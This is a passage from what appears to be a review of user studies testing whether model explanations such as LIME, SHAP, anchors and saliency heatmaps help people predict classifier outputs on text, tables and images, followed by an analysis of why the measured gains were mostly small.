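| Table: alcohol limit | Warren and colleagues | 127 | 59 | | Counterfactual +4.6, causal +2.4 | Not possible (never wrong) |

The average effect of the feature attributions is slightly below zero on text and about 5 points on tables. The comparison is crude because the averages give a result from a handful of students the same weight as the result from the 89 people who saw SHAP on product reviews. Only Hase and Bansal tested both kinds of data with the same design, and the difference they found for LIME could be due to chance.

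Results on tables also differ between studies. Menon and colleagues' LIME results on the census data are almost 15 points below Hase and Bansal's. That gap is wider than the 10-point gap between LIME's effects on income records and film reviews in Hase and Bansal's experiment. The participants may explain some of the difference between the studies, since Menon and colleagues tested crowd workers, while Hase and Bansal tested students with some technical training.

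Anchors don't show the same advantage on tables. Their average effect is about 1 point on text and half a point on tables, where results range from −9 to +18. So feature attributions probably work better on tables than on text, but the evidence is weak and doesn't extend to explanations in general.

### Columns come back and most words don't

Every census record has an age and a marital status, so a lesson about either column bears on the next record. Most of the words in a film review don't appear in the next one. LIME listed five words per review in Hase and Bansal's experiment, so the 16 reviews that students studied could explain at most 80 different words. Suppose each of these words appears in one review in 200, independently of the others. The chance that the next review contains a particular one is 0.5 percent, and the chance that it contains any of the 80 is

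$$1 - 0.995^{80} \approx 0.33$$

Two-thirds of reviews would contain none of the words the student had seen explained. Every row of a table has the same columns, so the student would always see an explained column again.

This flatters tables a little, because LIME gives its weights to values within a column. A weight for "executive" is no direct help with a nurse. But values recur too. The chance that at least one of $n$ examples contained a value or word that appears in a share $p$ of inputs is

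$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a numerical column has four equally common bins, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one of the 16 records a student has studied falls in the same bin as the next record. The chance that at least one of the 16 contains an occupation that 5 percent of people have is 56 percent. For a word that appears in one review in 200, the chance is 8 percent, and a student would have to study about 138 reviews to have an even chance of seeing it.

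The calculation is too pessimistic if people generalize from one word to similar words. Someone who learns that "sucks" counts against a film will assume that "awful" does too. That works when the classifier treats the two words alike, but learning that it counts the name "quentin" in a film's favor doesn't help people predict which other names it counts that way.

The recurrence of features across inputs also matters much less in counterfactual simulation, where the explanation is for the same input that the test alters. If recurrence were the main reason for the difference, LIME's advantage on tables should be much larger in forward simulation than in counterfactual simulation. Hase and Bansal's published averages don't show whether it was larger. The anchor results are another problem for this account, because the conditions in an anchor for a census record also refer to columns that every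 other record has.

### Testing the other reasons on hotel reviews

Text differs from tables in several other ways that could make explanations less useful. A word's effect can depend on its neighbours, as with "not bad". Altered reviews often read like nonsense. Readers also judge for themselves whether a review is favourable, and may disagree with the classifier.

Arora and colleagues tested a linear model that classified hotel reviews as real or fake. Explanations should have had a better chance of helping people here than on film reviews, because a word's neighbours don't change its effect on the model, people guessed the output for unaltered reviews, and they had little idea which reviews were fake. Yet even the model's exact coefficients made no clear difference.

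Strange wording can't explain the poor results on product reviews or on ChatGPT's writing, where people also predicted outputs for unaltered texts. Altered income records can be just as odd, since a random change could set someone's sex to female while they are still listed as a husband. But a reader can still look up each value in its column, while a few odd words can make a whole sentence hard to interpret. Columns can also depend on each other, as marriage and education did in an earlier example.

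The remaining difference between text and tables is that reviews contain many words, most of which rarely recur. A hotel review in this dataset averages over a hundred words, while a census record has 14 columns. Five LIME weights therefore cover about a third of a record but a much smaller share of a review. Arora and colleagues cite an experiment on property prices in which people could simulate a linear model with two features but not one with eight. By that standard, even a model of the full census table would be hard to simulate. LIME still didn't help with Menon and colleagues' classifiers, which used only five columns, so having few columns is not enough to make LIME useful.

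Another possibility is that LIME gives worse explanations on text. The words it highlighted were poor guides to the ChatGPT detectors and BERT. To separate this from the effect of the data type, researchers would have to compare text and tables using equally accurate explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a similar control for time series, which are measurements plotted over time. Participants predict the output of a simulated classifier after seeing highlighting meant to show which stretch of the plot it used. The highlighting overlaps with the correct stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent, depending on the group.

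### Heatmaps that show people where to look

For images, a feature attribution is usually a heatmap that colours the regions that most influenced the output. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) found that the same methods could help a lot on one set of images and not at all on another. They recruited 1,150 people online to predict the outputs of three classifiers. One distinguished huskies from wolves, one distinguished two families of leaves, and one distinguished red foxes from kit foxes.

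People studied 15 images in three batches of five, seeing the classifier's output for each image and either one kind of heatmap or none. After each batch, they predicted the classifier's output for seven new images without heatmaps. Nobody switched groups, so practice can't explain the differences between them. The table shows the accuracy of the group that studied without heatmaps and the effect of each method, averaged over the three tests.

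| | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without heatmaps (%) | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Grad-CAM (points) | +20.9 | +7.4 | −6.3 |
| Occlusion (points) | +13.3 | +7.4 | −4.5 |
| SmoothGrad (points) | +12.4 | +9.8 | −4.4 |
| Integrated gradients (points) | +9.5 | +8.3 | −1.3 |
| Gradient times input (points) | +4.1 | +4.5 | −3.2 |
| Saliency (points) | +4.0 | +9.6 | +0.1 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly improved people's predictions of the classifier on images of huskies and wolves. Saliency, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did so on images of leaves. No method made a significant difference on images of foxes.

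The husky classifier had learned to use the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. People can learn nearly everything they need to know from a heatmap over the snow, and they can apply it to the next picture because every picture has a background, just as every row in a table has the same columns. The researchers had also balanced these images by whether the model was correct, so people could not get this result by recognising wolves.

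Colin and colleagues argue that heatmaps fail when people need to know which feature of a region the classifier uses, as well as where the region is. A heatmap over a fox's ear doesn't show whether the classifier responds to a pointed ear or a broad one. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two categories looked, and found that heatmaps were less useful when the regions looked more alike. This explanation is sensible, but they used only three sets of images, which differ in many other ways. For example, the classifier made many mistakes on the foxes, and the researchers balanced those images. They did not balance the leaves, because they didn't expect lay people to know any botany.

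Tables also have an advantage because an attribution shows both the column and its value. For a census record, "hours per week, 50" needs no interpretation. A highlighted word in a text is just as clear, but it may not appear in other texts.

### Photographs, questions and birds

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a smaller gain. They asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a classifier would recognise a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each one, participants could look at 12 similar photographs with the classifier's results, and half the participants also saw heatmaps of those 12. Participants' predictions were correct 60.7 percent of the time with heatmaps and 55.1 percent without (p = .045). The confidence interval for the gain runs from just above zero to about 11 points.

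The classifier was right on only 6 of the 14 photographs, but people expected it to be right 67 percent of the time. Heatmaps did change what people noticed. Of the features that people with heatmaps thought the classifier might be using, 84 percent were ones a heatmap could highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 55 percent for people without heatmaps. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest two reasons why the heatmaps didn't help more. A feature such as a horse's legs looks different when the angle and size change in the next photograph. Heatmaps also can't easily show the influence of general qualities such as contrast, so people may stop considering those qualities.

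*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) found that heatmaps made no detectable difference to how well people predicted a model that answers questions about images. Each of 280 workers predicted the model's answers to one question, such as "Is it raining?", for 100 images. Some workers were shown the model's answer after each of their first 50 predictions. On the next 50 images they predicted its exact answer 51 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for workers without this feedback. Adding heatmaps or a chart of the model's confidence did not significantly improve on feedback alone, even when workers could still see them on the last 50 images.

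Workers who received feedback could learn, for example, that the model nearly always answers "no" to the question about rain. A heatmap of one image doesn't show this tendency. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

More recent image classifiers build explanations from parts of an object, such as a bird's head or wing. But the score for a part often depends on the rest of the image, much as a word's effect depends on its neighbours. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, built a classifier that processes each part separately, so a wing's score depends only on the wing's pixels. (It also scores pairs of parts.) Processing parts separately should make it easier for people to apply what they learn about wings from one bird to another.

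Their pilot study with 33 people doesn't test this. For each photograph, people saw four explanations, each giving the classifier's evidence for a different species, and picked the one they thought belonged to the true species. The researchers defined simulatability as the percentage of these choices that matched the classifier's own answer. It was 51.5 percent for the new classifier and between 33.3 and 46.5 percent for three other methods. Guessing would give 25 percent.

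Nobody had asked these people to predict the classifier's output, and no group worked without explanations, so the figures don't measure the effect of explanations. The explanations were on the screen and may have revealed the answer, since people could pick the species with the strongest evidence. With 99 answers per method, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the new classifier's lead over the next best method could easily be due to chance. In a separate task, people judged from a single explanation whether the classifier was right, and they did best with Grad-CAM, an ordinary heatmap.

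## Why most explanations helped so little

Explanations may help slightly more with tabular data than with text, but most gains were small for both. This has five plausible causes. The explanations may lack the information people need, or people may fail to extract and remember it. An explanation of one input may not apply to the next. People may already have their own way of answering and largely ignore the explanation. Finally, the gains may be real but too small for the experiments to detect. These causes can overlap, so the best evidence comes from experiments that rule some of them out.

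### Whether the explanation contains the answer

One way to check whether an explanation contains enough information is to give it to a program that is good at finding patterns. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues did this with a method they call SimEvals. For each type of explanation, they trained a neural network (the "agent") on roughly what a participant would see. In one test, they trained the agent on census records with explanations and the classifier's outputs, and it then predicted the outputs for new records. If an explanation doesn't improve even the agent's predictions, it probably won't improve people's either.

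The next table compares agents that trained on 16 examples with Hase and Bansal's students, who also studied 16 in the forward test.

| Explanation | Agents: correct (%) | Agents: gain (points) | Students: correct (%) | Students: gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | | 70.7 | |
| LIME weights alone | 86.3 | +4.0 | | |
| Anchor | 89.2 | +6.9 | 75.8 | +5.0 |
| LIME, full display | 94.2 | +11.9 | 81.9 | +11.3 |

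The agents scored 12 or 13 points higher than the students with each explanation and were almost as far ahead without one, so their lead probably has more to do with the records than with the explanations. The classifier was wrong on half of the students' test items, but Chen and colleagues don't mention balancing the agents' items this way. About three-quarters of the people in the census table earn $50,000 or less, so an agent could do well on an unbalanced sample by mostly answering "below".

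LIME eliminated 67 percent of the agents' errors and 38 percent of the students', and anchors eliminated 39 and 17 percent. The students still gained nearly as much as the agents because they had more errors to begin with, so the similar gains don't show that the explanations were the limiting factor.

This comparison has two problems. First, the agents saw explanations of the records whose outputs they had to predict, which the students never did. The full LIME display included the linear model's prediction for the record, which an agent could learn to copy. After 100 examples, agents were right every time with the full display and 91.8 percent of the time with only the weights. Second, the students' scores combine forward and counterfactual simulation, while the agents did only forward simulation. The comparison shows that LIME and anchors contained usable information about the income classifier,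 but not how much of it the students missed.

Chen and colleagues got a clearer result from their own experiment with 80 crowd workers, 20 per condition. The workers saw the height, length and price of an invented piece of furniture and predicted whether the pricing model would give a higher price if the piece were longer. Each piece had its own pricing model, so nobody could memorise the answer. The workers practised on 15 items with feedback and then answered 15 more without it.

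| Explanation | Agents, 4 examples (%) | Agents, 1,000 examples (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 60.3 | 48.6 |
| SHAP | 56.3 | 64.9 | 41.4 |
| LIME | 92.9 | 99.7 | 69.4 |

SHAP lacked information the agents needed. Its score for length compares the price at the current length with the average price, so it doesn't show whether the price would rise or fall if the length increased. LIME's weight for length does show this. Even after 1,000 examples, SHAP helped the agents by less than 5 points.

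An explanation that is useless for one question may be the best one for another. The ranking reversed when Chen and colleagues showed workers plots of the explanations for 1,000 records and asked whether the income model had been trained on faulty data, in which the average age replaced missing ages. Workers were right 67.4 percent of the time with SHAP, 48.0 percent with LIME and 40.7 percent with only the model's predictions.

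### What people extract and remember

The furniture experiment also shows people missing information that was in front of them. LIME gave agents nearly all the answers after four examples, but people were right only 69.4 percent of the time. Their scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 13 for people who saw no explanation. Chen and colleagues think that many workers, but not all, learned how to use the weights. Suppose that a share $s$ of them learned to answer every item correctly and the rest guessed. Then

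$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = 0.694$$

which gives $s \approx 0.39$, or about 8 of the 20 workers. The standard deviation would then be about 26 points, close to the real one. Forgetting is an unlikely reason, because the weights stayed on the screen and the rule is short (a positive weight for length means that a longer piece costs more).

People also misread the scores. In a pilot study, the instructions said that a positive score meant the measurement contributed to a high price. Several participants took this to mean that increasing the measurement would raise the price, which is right for LIME but can be wrong for SHAP. Chen and colleagues shortened the definition for the main study, but some workers may still have made the same mistake, since those given SHAP explanations did worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

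The experiment in *Rules or Weights?* gives a better idea of how much people lose by misreading an explanation and how much by forgetting it. Its 340 online participants used six columns of data to predict which of two groups a classifier would put a mushroom or a wine into. Some participants saw rules, shown as a decision tree with two or three levels, while others saw the weights of a linear model. Both explanations were global, so they applied to every record. The researchers chose the records so that a participant who followed either explanation exactly would predict the classifier's output 90 percent of the time.

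| | Mushrooms (%) | Wine (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Following the rules exactly | 90 | 90 |
| People with the rules on screen | 78.7 | 74.8 |
| People recalling the rules | 63.9 | 63.9 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 |

People lost 11 to 15 points when they could see the rules, and another 11 to 15 when they had to remember them, even though the tree was tiny. Every group received explanations, so some of people's performance from memory may have come from seeing the classifier's outputs rather than from the explanations.

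Weights were easier to remember but harder to use. People did about as well without the weights on screen as with them, but even with them they scored only 65.6 percent on the mushroom data. In an earlier study, student volunteers who thought aloud usually looked at the columns with the largest effects and estimated the total. One said "the exact math involved is too complicated for me" when the total was close to zero.

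The same three researchers tested local explanations in a separate experiment, *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026). They note that Hase and Bansal suggested forgetting and poor explanations as reasons for the weak results in their own study, but tested neither. For *CoAX*, 335 people predicted the outputs of classifiers for wine, forest and income records with five columns each. Some participants saw no explanations. Others saw LIME or SHAP scores, either with their signs or with the negative scores removed. After ten training records, everyone predicted the classifier's output for some new records with their explanations on screen and for others without them.

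Even on records without explanations, people who had trained with scores generally did better than people who had never seen scores, although the size and significance of the difference varied between tables. Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted several models of human reasoning to each person's answers. With signed scores on screen, a model that added up the scores always fitted best. Without them, this model fitted best in only 32 to 65 percent of sessions, depending on the table. In the other sessions, people seem to have gone back to watching a few columns that looked important, like the people who had never seen an explanation.

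These percentages are rough, because each fit relied on only 18 answers. But they support the complaint by Hase and Bansal's students that explanations were hard to remember. They also suggest that forgetting isn't the only problem, because even people who could see the scores apparently ignored them in 22 to 35 percent of sessions when the scores had no negative values.

Ordinary users would probably do worse than the people in these two experiments. The researchers excluded 165 people from the experiment with local scores and 300 from the one with rules and weights for failing questions about how to read the display.

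### Conditions that are sufficient but not necessary

Someone who understands and remembers a local explanation may still be unable to use it on the next input. One reason is that a condition can be sufficient for an output without being necessary for it. A condition is sufficient if the classifier always gives the output when the condition holds, and necessary if it never gives the output otherwise. If $A(z)$ is 1 when input $z$ meets the condition and 0 when it doesn't, and $y$ is the output, then

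$$\text{sufficient:}\quad \Pr\bigl(f(z)=y \mid A(z)=1\bigr) = 1$$

$$\text{necessary:}\quad \Pr\bigl(f(z)=y \mid A(z)=0\bigr) = 0$$

Suppose a filter marks an email as spam if it contains the word "lottery", or if it has a link and comes from an unknown sender. An anchor for one spam email might be the word "lottery". This rule is sufficient but not necessary, because the filter also marks emails without that word as spam if they have a link and come from an unknown sender.

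To see how little the rule helps, suppose that 2 percent of emails contain "lottery", 30 percent come from unknown senders, 40 percent have a link, and these features are independent. The share of emails that the filter marks as spam is

$$1 - 0.98 \times (1 - 0.3 \times 0.4) \approx 0.138$$

The word "lottery" appears in only about 15 percent of that spam. Someone who uses only this rule will answer "spam" when an email contains the word and "not spam" otherwise. On a test with equal numbers of spam and ordinary emails, they will get all the ordinary emails right but only 15 percent of the spam, for a score of about 57 percent.

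A counterfactual explanation has the opposite problem. For an email from an unknown sender with a link but no "lottery", the explanation could be that the filter would have accepted the email without the link. The link was necessary for blocking this email, but a link isn't sufficient, because the filter accepts links from known senders. A reader might wrongly conclude that the filter marks every email with a link as spam. On the same balanced test, this false rule would score about 80 percent, far more than the true rule about lotteries, because links are common and "lottery" is rare. So how well an explanation helps people predict new inputs depends on how many inputs it applies to, as well as on whether it is true.

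Some results fit this account. On average, Hase and Bansal's explanations did not improve people's predictions in forward simulation but improved them by about 6 points in counterfactual simulation, where the explanation was for the record that the test altered. In Arora and colleagues' experiment, only one explanation clearly helped people steer the classifier after the explanation was removed, and it included a global list of cue words. But both results could be due to memory instead of which cases an explanation covers, because people don't have to remember an explanation that is on screen, and a fixed list is easier to remember.

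The heatmap experiment on photographs of cats and horses comes closer to separating the two, because the explained examples stayed in view. Heatmaps still added less than 6 points. Most of what people learned from the examples may not have applied to the new photograph, or people may have struggled to interpret the heatmaps.

The experiment by Bin Rawshan and colleagues was a partial exception. Its participants did apply some of what they learned from the explained records to new ones. This was probably easier because there were only five columns, and every record had the same ones.

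### Answering from prior knowledge

People who already know how to classify a film review may rely on their own judgment and pay little attention to the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found signs of this in language models standing in for people. They asked four language models to predict the outputs of classifiers for film reviews, news stories, short biographies and expressions of emotion. A model typically saw 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predicted the outputs for 20 new texts. The classifier was right on half of the texts.

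Researchers tested LIME, concept explanations, and explanations written by a small language model. A concept explanation describes patterns in the classifier's internal activity and shows which categories each pattern supports. Here, the descriptions were lists of typical words. One list for biographies of dentists included "D.D.S." and "teeth".

Concept explanations raised the accuracy of three models by about 1 to 3 points. LIME produced a significant gain for only one model, and the written explanations produced no significant gains. The fourth model, Llama, mostly did worse with explanations. The four models made the same prediction 77 to 90 percent of the time whichever version of the instructions they received, including one with no examples or explanations.

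On one set of film reviews, the models' answers matched the true label more than 90 percent of the time when they had seen no examples, but matched the classifier's output only about half the time, as one would expect if the models were classifying the reviews themselves. Explicitly telling them to copy another classifier even when they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores.

On some other datasets, the models scored above 70 percent without any examples. On a balanced test, 70 percent means matching at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes. The models had no information about the classifier, so they probably got the same difficult texts wrong. Explanations helped most clearly on emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where the models' prior knowledge was less reliable.

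Hiding the names of the categories prevents this shortcut, but an explanation can then help people simply by revealing the names. When Poché and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0", the best explanation merely showed which name belonged to which label. It beat having no explanation by almost 14 points, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

The study shows that an explanation can contain useful information and still make little difference to a language model that has another way to answer, but it doesn't show that people behave the same way. The models were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not reason step by step before they answered. Mayne and colleagues found larger gains with other language models, mostly on tabular data. Poché and colleagues don't claim that the models ignored the explanations completely,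 since the models could have made some use of them even though the score changed little.

Separate evidence suggests that people sometimes rely on their own judgement. Some of Novoa-Paradela and colleagues' participants judged the product reviews for themselves, and most of Celar and Byrne's kept expecting the reversed alcohol app to behave normally. But this can't be the main reason for the small gains in every study. Arora and colleagues' workers had almost no idea how to spot a fake hotel review, yet no explanation detectably improved their guesses about the classifier.

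### Gains too small for the experiments to detect

Hase and Bansal's confidence intervals were so wide that their study could have missed a useful gain. Small samples explain why so few results in this literature are statistically significant, but not why the average gain is small, because chance raises an estimate about as often as it lowers it.

Small experiments can also detect large effects. Chen and colleagues' furniture experiment had only 20 people per group, yet LIME's 21-point advantage over no explanation was significant (p = .007). If explanations usually helped this much, small experiments would have detected the benefit more often.

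For a test that measures the same people before and after they see explanations, the number of people needed for an 80 percent chance of a significant result is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $\Delta$ is the true gain and $s$ is the standard deviation of people's individual gains. In Novoa-Paradela and colleagues' experiment, $s$ was about 14 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points would then take about 60 people for each type of explanation, and a gain of 3 points would take about 170. Few experiments have been this large. Novoa-Paradela and colleagues' experiment was large enough to make gains of more than about 4 points unlikely, so a larger sample would not have revealed a large benefit there.

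### Whether combining explanations helps

Showing people several types of explanation might help if each type leaves something out. Sun (2026) argues in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that different types give complementary views of a model. Highlighted words show which parts of the text mattered but not how they fit together. A written explanation is easier to follow, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

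Instead of showing both, Sun and collaborators used one type to improve the other. One method is for fact-checking, in which a language model judges whether evidence supports a claim. The method finds pairs of phrases in the claim and the evidence that agree or conflict, and steers the model to mention them when explaining its uncertainty. Another method trains a model to write explanations based on highlighted words. People generally found the resulting explanations less repetitive and more helpful, and automatic tests suggested that they reflected the model's behaviour better. But, as with LIME on ChatGPT's writing, good ratings don't show that people can predict the model.

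Showing people several types of explanation at once has had mixed results. Hase and Bansal's composite explanation hardly helped with income records, and Hong and Roth's sentences became less useful for predicting Llama when a single word accompanied them. But a list of cue words made highlights more useful to the workers in Arora and colleagues' study, perhaps because it also suggested words to add. A second explanation that mostly repeats the first gives people more to read but little new information about the classifier.

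People may also choose the explanation they can use fastest instead of the most accurate one. In *Rules or Weights?*, one group saw rules on some records and weights on others, chosen at random. The researchers' model of human reasoning predicted that this group would mostly rely on rules, even for wine, where weights would have been slightly more accurate. In the model, following the rules took about 9 seconds and using the weights took about 11. But the group never saw both explanations for the same record, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can combine them.

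A proper test of combining two types of explanation would compare four groups of people, who see the first type, the second, both, or neither. Without all four groups, researchers can't tell whether the combination helps more than the better of the two types alone.

### Which causes have the most support

The best-supported cause is that people fail to extract or remember what the explanation contains. Following a small decision tree exactly would have given people the right answer 90 percent of the time, but they did much worse than that while looking at the tree, and worse still from memory. The tree applied to every record and contained enough information to reach 90 percent, so the gap can't be explained by the tree covering only some records or by missing information.

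The next reason is missing information, which the furniture experiment demonstrates directly for SHAP. It probably also explains some of LIME's failures on text, where the highlighted words often had little to do with the output. It is a weaker explanation for the results on income records, since agents predicted the income classifier better with LIME and anchors.

The limited reach of local explanations ranks third among the reasons. It follows from how anchors and counterfactual explanations work, and it fits the weak results in forward simulation, but no experiment has clearly separated its effect from that of forgetting. It may rank higher for text, where most words don't recur, than for small tables.

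Prior knowledge ranks fourth because it applies mainly to easy or familiar tasks. It accounts well for the results on product reviews but poorly for those on hotel reviews.

The small size of the experiments is the least important reason for the small gains, although most of the experiments were clearly too small. Larger ones would show more precisely whether an explanation adds 2 points or 6, but they are unlikely to find large gains.
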